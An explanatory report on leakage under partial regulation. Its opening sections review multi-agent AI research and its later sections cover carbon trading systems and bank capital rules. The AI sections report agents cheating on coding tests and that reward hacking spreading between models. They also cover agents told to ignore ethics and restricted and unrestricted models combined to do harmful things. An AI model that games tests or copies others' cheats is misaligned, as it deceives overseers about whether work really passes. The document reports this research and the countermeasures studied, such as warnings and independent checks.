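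The strongest claim for the importance of structure comes from a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. Its full title adds that safety and fairness do not depend on how large the models are or how well aligned. Interaction topology means which systems see which others' output, in what order, and how the group reaches a decision.

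Bajaj and colleagues generated 5,760 loan applications and had four agents assess them: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents spoke in turn and saw what earlier agents had said. With a small Llama model of 3 billion parameters, changing only the speaking order moved the approval rate from 36.4% to 95.4%. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this effect.

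Some of the paper's results count against its claim about scale. The gap between speaking orders was 59 percentage points for the small model but 21.7 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When the agents voted separately and a judge combined their views, the small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores, while the large one approved 75% of them and 90% of those with high scores. In one result that supports the claim, the large models' agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, whereas the small model's agents corrected about 20%. Larger models deferred more to the first speaker, even though changing the first speaker affected the outcome less.

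The claim about alignment is untested because Bajaj and colleagues never varied alignment. Shen and colleagues varied both alignment and team structure. They sampled 90 consulting teams with different structures, sizes and roles, and instructed some agents to ignore ethics. Structure had little effect on the ethics score, but the score was higher when a larger share of agents did not have those instructions.

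Vaid's experiments support the same conclusion. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, nearly every GPT-5.6 Luna agent cheated, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude clearly understood the problem, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. However, Srinivasan and colleagues greatly changed what teams did by reassigning responsibility while keeping the model the same. The structure of a system matters a lot in some tasks, but the evidence does not show that it matters more than alignment.

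### Pairing a limited system with an unlimited one

Nearly all of these experiments connect copies of one model and give them the same rules. The problem is different when only some systems are limited, because a restricted model then works beside one that its developer does not control.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models until they cheated on coding tests. They then gave code from these models as examples to 14 models without that training, some of them far more capable. After seeing ten examples from the more influential of the two, GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.4% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 85%. Code from models that had not gone through the full training led to almost no cheating.

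A low cheating rate does not always indicate good behaviour, because a weak model may be unable to carry out the cheat. A low rate can also rise when conditions change. On tasks where GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again with feedback, it cheated in up to about a quarter of cases with examples from the same source.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread down a chain of agents, each of which learns from the last one's passing code:

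R = kθ ÷ u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it adopts the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and u is its success rate when none does. The cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If an agent sees five examples and θ is 10%, R is about 1.7 on a task that agents solve 30% of the time, but about 0.6 on a task they solve 80% of the time, because honest solutions crowd out the cheat. In the experiments, cheating faded on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on hard ones, even after the original cheating model had left.

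In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that a restricted strong model and an unrestricted weak one could together do harmful things that neither could do reliably alone. Both models were from 2023 or 2024. The result is consistent with Spera's theorem about combined capabilities.

None of these experiments measures a leakage rate. That would require running the same mixed group twice, with and without a limit on some of its members, and counting how much more of the forbidden activity the unlimited members carried out when the limit was on. Hu and colleagues show bad behaviour spreading to models that had not learned it, but they do not show that a limit on some models moves activity to others.

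### When connection helps

The channels that spread cheating can also spread warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents copied an unlabelled cheat when nobody objected. When one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 copied it, and after two warnings only 2 did. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied goals that agents pass to one another in ordinary messages, and found that these goals failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

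Honest solutions can also displace cheats. When Hu and colleagues had an agent combine several coders' solutions, the final version almost never contained a cheat if an honest coder had also passed the tests. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats too, but they rejected some genuine solutions.

Even a fairly simple independent check can help. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told agents predicting students' exam results to favour one sex in borderline cases. Adding a conventional statistical predictor, and a judge to settle disagreements, cut the bias from a single affected prediction agent by 74% on average. The protection weakened when the judge had the same biased instructions.

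Wu and colleagues also say that biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. With Gemini 3, the combined effect was 0.366, compared with a sum of 0.188. But the combined effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models in that set of results.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed better collective judgement when they talked before answering than when their separate answers were combined. Each model's own judgement also improved. The benefit depended on using models from different families, so experiments that connect copies of a single model would miss it.

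## Carbon limits: how much pollution moved elsewhere

Climate economists have published hundreds of leakage rates, whereas the experiments with AI agents produced none. Many of these rates concern emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions, issues permits for that amount and lets companies trade them. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* reports that 38 such systems covered about 23% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. Companies under a cap therefore often compete with others that need no permits.

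### Routes out of a carbon limit

Politicians and companies talk most about pollution moving through trade in goods, as when customers import steel from mills that pay no carbon price. It moves more slowly through investment, when a mill's owner keeps it running but builds the next one abroad. A company that already has plants in both places can shift production between them without building anything. Electricity is even easier to replace, because power stations on both sides of a border may already feed the same grid.

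The fuel price channel is the hardest to observe because a slightly lower world price spreads its effect over every country that buys the fuel.

Emissions can even leak within the regulated territory. Trading systems usually exempt small emitters, and in modelling by Kurz and by Zhang and colleagues, both covered in the review, these exemptions shifted business towards exempt firms that pollute more.

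Clean technology can spread by the same routes and make leakage negative. Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama each run a trading system for large facilities, and companies there cut emissions at facilities both inside and outside the systems. Presumably, a firm that learns to run one building efficiently can do the same in others. But the review included no ex-post studies of clean technology spreading from regulated countries to others, so the measurements may leave out part of the benefit.

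### What the simulations predict

Most studies that estimate a climate policy's effects in advance use a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for a whole economy in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. Economists run the model with and without the policy and compare emissions in each region.

The older benchmark, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013), collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without a border adjustment (a charge on imports that matches the domestic carbon cost), leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. The highest estimate was 41%, far below the 100% at which increases elsewhere would cancel out a policy's cuts. With a border adjustment, the mean fell to 6%, and some estimates were negative.

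*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* gives a mean of 27% across 25 ex-ante studies, with a range from −8% to 90%. This doesn't mean leakage has doubled since 2013, because the two reviews covered different mixes of models. Branger and Quirion drew mainly on general equilibrium models, whereas 36% of the studies in the newer set used narrower ones, often of a single industry or fuel. Other things equal, the general equilibrium models gave leakage rates 17 percentage points lower, perhaps because adjustments elsewhere in the economy dampen the effect. Earlier reviews, however, found the opposite pattern. The newer review also warns against applying its mean to other trading systems.

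### What happened after the limits began

In 2013 Branger and Quirion could report that ex-post studies had found no evidence of leakage at all. That is no longer true, but the evidence differs greatly by route. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* pooled the ex-post studies that had a low risk of bias:

| What may have moved | Studies pooled | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Result |
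|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | No clear effect |
| Electricity generation | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) | Probably some increase outside |
| Emissions within a company | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | No clear effect |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) | Clear increase outside |

These effects are not leakage rates, and their sizes are hard to compare across rows because the underlying studies measured different things, such as imports, power generation and numbers of foreign subsidiaries. Each row also draws on only three or four studies. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no leakage but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

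Results also differed between trading systems, which the averages do not show. Companies in China's regional pilot markets moved emissions to sister firms that the pilots did not cover, while a study of multinationals operating inside and outside the EU found no significant shift. Among studies of trade in goods, only Wang and Kuusi detected leakage from the EU system, and it was small. They measured the carbon embodied in imports, which can rise even if the volume of trade does not.

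The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* also looks at embodied carbon, but covers many kinds of climate policy. It uses data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 to estimate a leakage rate for each sector in each country. The median rate is about 3% and the mean is 14%.

A few industries with very high leakage can produce a gap like that. If seven country–sector pairs had leakage rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 15% and 70%, the median would be 3% but the mean would be 14%. The typical industry would lose almost nothing, but a politician from the country with the 70% industry would still be right to worry.

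The share of the world's total reduction that leaks away depends on how much each industry cuts, so neither number measures it. If the industry with 70% leakage supplied only 2 of every 100 tonnes cut, and the other six shared the rest equally, total leakage would be about 6%.

The kind of policy mattered too. Carbon taxes and trading systems raised both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit imported. Support for clean technology tended to lower that second figure, which is consistent with the technology spreading abroad.

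### California: moving production between a company's own plants

California's trading system began in 2013 and covered power stations and factories that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. No other American state had a comprehensive carbon limit on industry, so a company with plants in several states could avoid the cost without leaving the country. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 industrial plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Eighty-five of the companies had plants in California, and 70 of those also had plants elsewhere.

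The economists separated companies that could easily raise money from financially constrained ones, which tended to be smaller and more indebted. They grouped the companies using data from 2003 to 2008, so that the carbon limit could not have influenced which group a company fell into.

After 2013, financially constrained companies cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. They also raised emissions at those other plants by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no presence in California. Companies with easy access to money did neither.

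The 33% is the gap between the Californian plants and plants that were themselves emitting more, partly because of the limit, so it does not mean that Californian emissions fell by a third. Subtracting the 29% rise from the 33% gap suggests that the Californian plants ended up only about 4% below plants whose owners had no Californian operations. With stricter controls for industry trends, the gap is 28% and the rise is 18%, a difference of about 10%. This is rough arithmetic on separate statistical estimates, but it is consistent with the one company that Bartram and colleagues describe in detail. That fuel producer cut emissions at one of its largest Californian refineries by 8% over three years and raised them by more than 10% at some of its largest refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas.

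Constrained companies with plants on both sides of the state border increased their total emissions by about 21%. In a blog post about the study, Bartram and colleagues put the increase at 18%. By either figure, leakage within these companies exceeded 100%.

A shortage of money matters so much because it leaves a company with partly idle plants to which it can move production. Permits cost a constrained company with high-emission plants roughly $20 million, equivalent to about 9% of the average company's tax bill, but the Californian plants could still make a profit. A company that can borrow cheaply runs every profitable plant it owns, so it has little idle capacity and no reason to stop producing in California. A company that can't borrow cheaply must choose between profitable plants, and it leaves the less attractive ones partly idle. When the carbon limit made California more expensive,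 some of those plants became the better choice.

The details support this explanation. Emissions rose mainly at plants that did the same work as the Californian ones and had spare capacity. Emissions per dollar of sales did not change, so the companies were moving production rather than becoming cleaner in one place and dirtier in another. They were not simply following economic growth either, since California's economy grew faster than the rest of the country's after 2013. When Bartram and colleagues repeated the analysis as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the limit, they found no similar shift.

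These findings don't show that California's system raised total emissions, because the main sample left out utilities and many of the companies in it had no trouble raising money. The 29% figure may also overstate the increase outside California. If a Texas refinery expanded by taking customers from a nearby rival, the rival's emissions would fall, and the measured gap between the two would grow by more than total emissions did.

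### Power grids in the north-eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps carbon dioxide from power stations in a group of north-eastern states, nine of which belonged in 2018. Their power stations compete in wholesale markets with others that need no permits. The states anticipated that generation might shift to these uncapped sources. Their 2005 founding agreement called for regular reports on whether this was happening, according to RGGI's own monitoring report.

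Some electricity generation did shift out of the RGGI member states. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission and found that RGGI reduced coal-fired generation in those states and increased gas-fired generation in the surrounding region, even though permits were cheap. A small difference in cost can be enough to shift production when buyers cannot tell one supplier's product from another's.

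A smaller share of the pollution moved than of the electricity, because the replacement came from gas. For example, if a coal plant emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant emits 0.4, leakage is only 40% even when neighbouring gas plants replace every megawatt-hour that the coal plants stop producing. It would be 100% if the replacement came from coal plants with the same emissions rate.

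Other studies are less reassuring. Most of the studies covered in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* found that coal-fired capacity outside RGGI grew, though the pooled effect on coal generation there was small. Maguire and Munasib found that RGGI lowered emissions from coal-fired electricity but not the power sector's total emissions, and that there was some leakage to neighbouring states. Gas prices were falling during the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the switch to gas RGGI caused. Zhou and Huang attributed more of it to cheap gas than to the cap.

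A study of the grid also doesn't show what happens to the coal that power stations no longer burn. Daubanes and colleagues estimated 42% leakage from an American switch from coal to gas, but noted that the United States had exported more coal and that world gas production had risen. Counting both could push leakage above 100%.

Pollution leaks between connected grids only if their operators are free to respond to prices. Regulated monopolies run China's grid, and the government has largely directed the move away from coal, so leakage through electricity trade is less likely there than in America's competitive markets, according to the review.

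### The European waterbed

The EU's emissions trading system can undo one country's climate measure even if no factory moves and every country involved is regulated. All members share one cap, and other countries can use the permits that the first no longer needs.

Suppose the cap allows 1,000 million tonnes over the life of the system, and one country closes coal plants that would have emitted 10 million. The EU still issues permits for all 1,000 million, so permits for 10 million are now spare. The permit price falls until somebody buys them, perhaps a cement maker in another country that would otherwise have installed cleaner equipment. Total emissions are still 1,000 million tonnes, so leakage is 100%. This is a complete waterbed effect, named for the way pushing down one part of a waterbed raises the rest.

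During the recession that began in 2008, factories produced less and needed fewer permits, but the cap stayed the same. This may have helped keep permit prices low for almost a decade, according to *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices* (Bruninx and Ovaere, 2022).

The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When companies hold too many unused permits, the EU auctions fewer new ones and puts the difference in the reserve. A 2018 reform required the EU, from 2023, to permanently cancel permits in the reserve above a certain number. Perino (2018) pointed out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that national policies that reduced a country's need for permits could now cause some permits to be cancelled.

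In the example, the 10 million spare permits join the surplus. While the surplus is above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24% of it each year. It therefore absorbs 2.4 million of the extra permits in the first year, 1.8 million of the remaining 7.6 million in the second, and about 7.5 million within five years. If the reserve is already full, the EU cancels an equal number. Leakage falls from 100% to about 25%. (This leaves out delays in the accounting and any change in the permit price.)

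The reserve's effect is temporary because it stops absorbing permits once the surplus drops below 833 million. In most models, this happens around 2030, according to CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026). If a country closes a coal plant after that, the permits it frees stay in the market and other companies can use them.

Announcing a closure far in advance can increase total emissions. If companies learn today that a large coal plant will close in 2035, they expect permits to be cheap then and have less reason to save them now. The price falls and they emit more. That shrinks the surplus, so the reserve takes in fewer permits and the EU cancels fewer. In the most extreme simulation by Bruninx and Ovaere, which used rules the European Commission proposed in 2021, each tonne saved late added more than two tonnes to total emissions. Perino (2019) told an audience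 in Helsinki that the reform had replaced a clear but unintuitive system with a highly complex one.

By mid-2026 the EU had cancelled about 3.4 billion permits. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to end cancellation. CE Delft estimated that this would add about 400 million tonnes of emissions (range 200 to 600 million). In October, governments and the European Parliament instead agreed to keep cancellation but raise the reserve's threshold for it from 400 million to 700 million permits (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78 (Votemap, *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*).

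This change could bring the waterbed effect back sooner. A permit that enters the reserve is now cancelled only if the reserve grows past 700 million. CE Delft expected the reserve to reach about 800 million if the EU stopped cancelling permits altogether, but its estimates imply a range of roughly 600 million to 1 billion. At the low end, the reserve would never reach the threshold, and every permit that entered it because of a national measure would eventually return to the market.

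### Why measured leakage is often low

During the first three phases of its emissions trading system, the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. Most after-the-fact studies of trade cover this period, so they measured the effects of a limit that cost many exposed factories little. Energy was also a small share of many firms' total costs, and some firms could pass the carbon price on to customers. Recessions, electricity prices and swings in demand affected trade more than permits did.

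Moving is expensive as well. A cement works or steel mill is a large investment that its owner cannot move, so a modest carbon price may not justify leaving. This expense affected how the Californian companies responded. They quickly shifted production to plants they already had, and constrained companies became more likely to sell plants in California, but they did not buy more plants in other states.

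Pirlot's suggestion that past policies were too weak to drive anyone away is reasonable for trade in goods, but it fits investment less well. China's pilot markets had an average price of only about $5 per tonne, yet researchers found that companies moved investment out of the regulated regions within three years. Simulations disagree on whether stricter limits increase leakage. Branger and Quirion found that leakage rates rose with the size of the required cut, while *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* found no significant link with the target and a very slight fall in leakage at higher carbon prices.

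Ex-post methods also miss some leakage. A study that compares regulated firms with similar unregulated ones cannot detect leakage caused by a fall in the world price of coal, because both groups face the same price. Trade statistics for a whole sector can fail to show differences between companies. The chemical industry, for example, includes pharmaceutical makers, which compete more on innovation than on the cost of energy.

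Investment studies detect changes that trade data show only years later, if at all. Under the Chinese pilots, regulated companies set up more subsidiaries in unregulated parts of China and abroad. Companies under the EU system also invested more outside it, particularly in trade-intensive industries and those with little capital tied up in one place. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti found that the overall effect in the EU was small.

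These results are hard to convert into tonnes of emissions. A new foreign subsidiary might be a steel mill or a sales office, and it might have opened anyway because the local market was growing. China's Belt and Road programme was also making foreign investment cheaper for Chinese companies then. Still, a factory can run for decades, so investment leakage that looks minor after three years could matter much more after twenty. Many simulations leave out this kind of leakage because they assume that capital cannot cross borders.

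### What predicts high leakage

Coverage has one of the clearest effects in the simulations. For every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions under the limit, estimated leakage falls by about 4.7 percentage points. Leakage also depends on which countries join. Paroussos and colleagues estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would be 28% if the EU acted alone, but only 3% if China joined, because China makes so many energy-intensive goods that its joining would bring much of the outside supply under the limit. China's participation would do less to reduce leakage through cheaper fuel, and Boeters and Bollen stress that including fuel exporters is important for that.

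Leakage is higher in small open economies than in large ones, and higher for basic metals than for most manufactured goods, according to the OECD paper. It may also be higher under state and regional limits than under national ones, because goods, electricity and investment usually cross internal borders more easily. RGGI, California and the Chinese pilots fit this pattern, but Tokyo and Saitama do not. The simulations also show no significant difference between regional and national systems.

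Measures against leakage are only partly effective. In the simulations, border adjustments and subsidies tied to output together lowered the leakage rate by about 9 percentage points. Both protect domestic producers from cheaper competitors, but neither stops other countries from burning the fuel that regulated countries no longer buy.

Among companies that can shift production, how much they shift depends heavily on the alternatives they already have. Bartram and colleagues estimated that the shift out of California by constrained companies was more than three times as strong towards nearby states as towards distant ones. On one measure of environmental regulation, nearly all of it went to states with weaker rules. Companies that had spent unusually little on research and equipment before the limit shifted nearly four times as much as those that had spent more. The data don't show how much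 of that spending went on cutting emissions, but companies without a cheap way to cut them have more reason to move their pollution elsewhere.

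## Bank rules: how much lending moved to less regulated lenders

A loan is easier to move than a refinery because neither the borrower nor its business has to relocate. If one bank refuses a company, another lender can make the same loan, and a bank that has already lent can sell the loan. Supervisors keep detailed records of who lends to whom, so economists can sometimes follow a single loan out of the regulated sector.

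### Why a capital requirement raises the cost of a loan

Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2020) note in *Which Banks are (Over) Levered?* that debt finances about 90% of banks' assets. The rest is capital, which comes from the owners. Suppose a bank pays 4% a year on its debt and its shareholders expect 12%. If it must fund 8% of a £100 loan with capital, the money for the loan costs

92 × 4% + 8 × 12% = £4.64 a year

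With an 11% requirement, the cost is £4.88 per £100 lent. A lender that still faces the 8% requirement can charge £0.24 less and earn the same profit. On a £50 million loan, that saves the borrower £120,000 a year, which is a good reason to switch.

The calculation assumes that the 4% and the 12% stay fixed. But a bank with more capital is safer, so its lenders and shareholders might accept lower returns. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved in the 1950s that, under idealised conditions, these lower returns exactly cancel the extra cost. If those conditions held for banks, a capital requirement would not move any lending elsewhere.

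*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) finds that limits on banks do not hold when other lenders are less regulated. Capital can be expensive for banks because tax systems favour debt and investors distrust new shares in a bank whose loans they cannot judge. Share prices tend to fall when a company announces a share issue, but not when it announces ordinary borrowing. Economists disagree about how much these effects matter, and Anat Admati and colleagues doubt that capital is very expensive for banks.

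Even if capital is expensive, requiring more of it might not change total lending. Some banks hold far more capital than the rules require because their investors insist on it, so they could ignore a small increase. Other lenders could also replace every loan that regulated banks stop making.

### Branches of foreign banks in Britain

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate capital requirement for each bank. The requirements averaged 10.8% of risk-weighted assets and ranged from 8% to 23%. They applied to British-owned banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain. These branches were legally part of their parent banks and followed the capital rules of the parents' home countries, which typically required 8%. A British bank and a foreign branch could therefore offer the same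 British borrower the same loan under different capital rules.

Aiyar and colleagues used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches. They looked only at lending to businesses outside finance, partly because banks often moved mortgages off their books in those years, which would have distorted the figures.

A regulator might raise the requirement for a bank whose loans were going bad, and such a bank would probably lend less anyway. This was less of a problem with the FSA, because its reviews focused on how banks organised themselves and reported information, much more than on their finances. An inquiry into the failure of the bank Northern Rock later criticised this kind of supervision, but the approach helped researchers because it meant the FSA changed requirements for reasons that had little to do with lending. Aiyar and colleagues found that loan losses did not predict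 the changes. They also adjusted for differences in demand for loans, using employment growth in the industries each bank lent to.

An increase of one percentage point in a bank's capital requirement reduced its lending growth by 5.7 to 8 percentage points over the quarter of the change and the next three. That is roughly what would happen if banks met the rule by shrinking. A bank that raised its capital ratio from 10.8% to 11.8% without raising capital would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about 8.5%. Aiyar and colleagues found no significant evidence that banks raised more capital when the FSA asked for a higher ratio.

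To find out who picked up the business, the economists compared each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They isolated the part of those banks' lending cuts that came from capital requirements. For every 1% that the regulated banks cut, the branch increased its own lending by about 3%. The branches were much smaller, however, so their 3% was worth less. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of lending and the average branch £0.63 billion, which gives

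Fall at regulated banks: 1% × 104 × £9.5 billion = £9.9 billion

Rise at branches: 3% × 173 × £0.63 billion = £3.3 billion

Leakage: 3.3 ÷ 9.9 = about 33%

About a third of the lost lending therefore reappeared at the branches, more than twice the 14% average leakage in Branger and Quirion's collection of carbon simulations. The branches' response ranged from 2.7% to 3.3% across six versions of the statistical model, which would put leakage between 30% and 36%.

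The true figure may be higher because a company could also borrow directly from a bank abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues thought that branches accounted for most of the leakage, since lending to ordinary companies depends on local knowledge that a distant bank lacks. Regulated banks did not noticeably take one another's customers. Their requirements averaged about 11%, so they lacked the branches' cost advantage. There was also weak evidence that branches responded more strongly to increases in requirements than to reductions, which is discouraging for a regulator hoping to restrain a boom.

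The 33% figure is also the leakage rate for risk if the regulator wants to slow down a credit boom, because a pound lent by a branch adds as much to the boom as a pound lent by a bank. If the regulator instead wants to prevent bank failures, the figure leaves out a large part of the benefit, because regulated banks end up with more capital behind every loan they keep, even if some of their customers go elsewhere. The branches were also regulated, though under weaker rules, and a collapse would have hurt the parent bank's home country as well as Britain.

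### Mortgages in the United States

Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of American home loans between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018). Some of these lenders operated mainly online. Bank rules tightened and technology improved at about the same time, so the growth could have come from either.

Buchak and colleagues separated the effect of regulation from that of online technology by comparing places. They studied four increases in the burden on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect payments on mortgages, lawsuits over past lending, and the transfer of some lenders to a new supervisor. These increases affected some places more than others, depending on which banks operated there, whereas a convenient website is available everywhere. Banks withdrew more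 from the places where their burden rose more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

Buchak and colleagues then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much of the growth came from each cause. They attributed about 55% of it to regulation and 35% to technology in a draft, and roughly 60% and 30% in the published version. Online lenders charged higher interest rates to the borrowers most likely to value convenience, so technology did more than help them undercut the banks.

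The 60% is the share of shadow bank growth due to regulation. It is not the leakage rate, which is the share of the lending cut by banks under the rules that moved to shadow banks. Suppose shadow banks expand by $100 billion, of which $60 billion is due to regulation. If the rules made banks cut $60 billion of lending, leakage is 100%. If they made banks cut $200 billion, leakage is 30%, but the study's figure is still 60%.

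The lender that makes a loan also does not always keep the risk. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that online lenders relied almost entirely on the support that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give to the mortgage market. These two government-backed companies buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. If a shadow bank sells a loan it has made to Fannie Mae, most of the risk that the homeowner will default passes to Fannie Mae, just as it would if a bank had made and sold the loan. In such cases, moving lending from banks to shadow banks may change the total risk of default very little, unless the shadow banks are less careful about whom they lend to.

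A different bank rule did encourage looser lending. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly in a crisis. American regulators gave favourable treatment to securities backed by mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, and the price of those mortgages rose. Gete and Reher (2020) found that this made funding cheaper for the nonbanks that made the loans and sold them on, and that these lenders relaxed their standards and made more FHA loans. The effect accounted for 22% of the growth in nonbanks' share of the whole mortgage market between 2013 and 2015.

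Nonbanks gained here because the rule raised the price of something they sold, even though it did not directly make a mortgage more expensive for banks. A study that counted only customers leaving banks would miss this effect. The fuel price channel in carbon policy works in a similar way.

### Corporate loans from banks short of capital

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, in which several lenders each take a share. Syndicated term loans pay out the whole sum at the start. In the United States, nonbanks funded about 20% of these term loans in 1993 and about 70% by 2014. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, used a confidential register of syndicated loans to test whether banks short of capital had contributed to the change.

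A bank may sell its share of a loan because it needs capital or because the borrower is in trouble. Irani and colleagues therefore compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so the borrower's problems could not explain why some banks sold their shares and others kept theirs. Banks with less capital were more likely to sell, and the difference was larger when borrowing from other banks was expensive.

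Some of those shares went to other banks, but many went to nonbanks. A drop of 2.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) in the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was associated with a rise of 3.25 points in the nonbank share, about a seventh of the sample average of 23.1%. That is small compared with the rise from 20% to 70% over two decades, so weak bank capital can explain only part of the shift.

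A bank that is short of capital may sell loans because of other problems. To address this, Irani and colleagues used the American version of Basel III, the international capital rules agreed after the financial crisis. Unexpected details in that version left some banks with capital shortfalls unrelated to their corporate lending. These banks also sold loans to nonbanks.

How much risk leaves the banks depends on which loans they sell. A troubled loan requires more capital than a sound one, so selling it frees more capital. On one measure of capital, the link between weak capital and loan sales was nearly four times as strong for loans that supervisors had marked as troubled as for sound loans. On another measure, the link was about the same for both. If the first result is right, the loans that banks sell are worse than average, and the leakage rate for risk would be higher than the share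 of lending that moved.

Irani and colleagues cite two studies that found similar shifts in lending to households. In the German study, stricter capital requirements moved consumer credit from banks to online platforms where people lend to one another. In the American study, a law restricting credit card issuers led people to borrow from finance companies instead. Stricter rules are not the only cause of nonbank growth, however. Neuhann and Saidi argue that nonbanks gained ground in syndicated lending partly because the United States let banks enter more kinds of business.

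### How the risk returns to banks

A nonbank that takes over a risky loan may get the money for it from a bank. This is the main reason to doubt that a rule has removed a risk just because the loan has left the regulated sector.

In 2013 American regulators issued guidance telling banks to be more careful about leveraged lending, or lending to companies that already have a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* that the guidance reduced such lending by large, closely supervised banks, but only after the regulators clarified it in 2014. Nonbanks took over some of the business. They also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans.

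The word "possibly" is important, and Irani and colleagues describe the result just as cautiously. The study shows that nonbanks lent more and borrowed more, but because money is interchangeable, nobody can tell which borrowed dollars paid for which loans. Kim and colleagues also did not find that nonbanks had looser lending standards than banks. The evidence is therefore stronger for a funding tie than for a decline in loan quality.

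How much risk returns to banks depends on how much of its own money the nonbank puts in. A fund might lend $100 million to a company, using partly its investors' money and partly a loan from a bank. The bank loses money only after the investors have lost all of theirs. The following figures are invented and are for a fund with no other assets.

| Who lends to the company | Bank's loss if the company fails to repay $30 million | Bank's loss if it fails to repay $60 million |
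|---|---|---|
| The bank | $30 million | $60 million |
| A fund with $40 million from investors and $60 million from the bank | $0 | $20 million |
| A fund with $10 million from investors and $90 million from the bank | $20 million | $50 million |

The first fund protects the bank well against an ordinary default and somewhat against a very bad one, while the second protects it much less. Either way, the bank's loan to the fund looks safer than a loan to the company, so the rules may allow the bank to hold less capital against it. A regulator that counts only direct loans to indebted companies would record the same success with both funds.

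The growth of nonbank financial intermediaries (NBFIs), which hold about half of the world's financial assets, therefore does not show how much risk has left the banks. *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024), by Viral Acharya, Nicola Cetorelli and Bruce Tuckman, argues that banks and nonbanks are so closely connected that activities have changed form, rather than risk simply migrating from one to the other. For example, a bank that used to lend to a company now lends to a fund that lends to the company. Nonbanks also rely on banks for funding more than banks rely on them.

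The financial crisis that began in 2007 is the best-known case of risk returning to the banks. Large banks had set up separate companies to hold mortgages and other loans. These companies paid for the loans by borrowing for short periods, often a few weeks, and the banks guaranteed that investors would get their money back. The banks used this arrangement to hold less capital, since the guarantees required much less than keeping the loans on their own books. When investors became worried about mortgages in the summer of 2007 and stopped renewing their loans to the companies, the banks had to honour the guarantees and bore most of the losses.

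Risk can return even if the bank gives no guarantee and doesn't lend to the buyer. Irani and colleagues studied loans that banks had fully sold to unconnected nonbanks before the crisis. In 2008, companies whose loans had a larger nonbank share found it harder to renew them and did not replace the lost credit with other syndicated loans. Those loans also fell further in price. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher before the crisis accounted for about 19% of the average fall in loan prices during 2008.

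Banks that still held shares in the same loans faced falling market prices and borrowers who had lost part of their credit. These links are weaker than a guarantee, but a bank cannot cut them by selling its own share more carefully, because they come from the other lenders' actions.

### When displacement is harmless or useful

Banks are fragile because they make long loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If a loan moves to a lender whose funding is harder to withdraw, the financial system may be safer even though the loan is just as risky. A fund whose investors have agreed to leave their money in for ten years cannot suffer a run during that time. If its loans go bad, its investors lose money, but the fund does not have to sell everything at once, and no depositors lose access to their wages.

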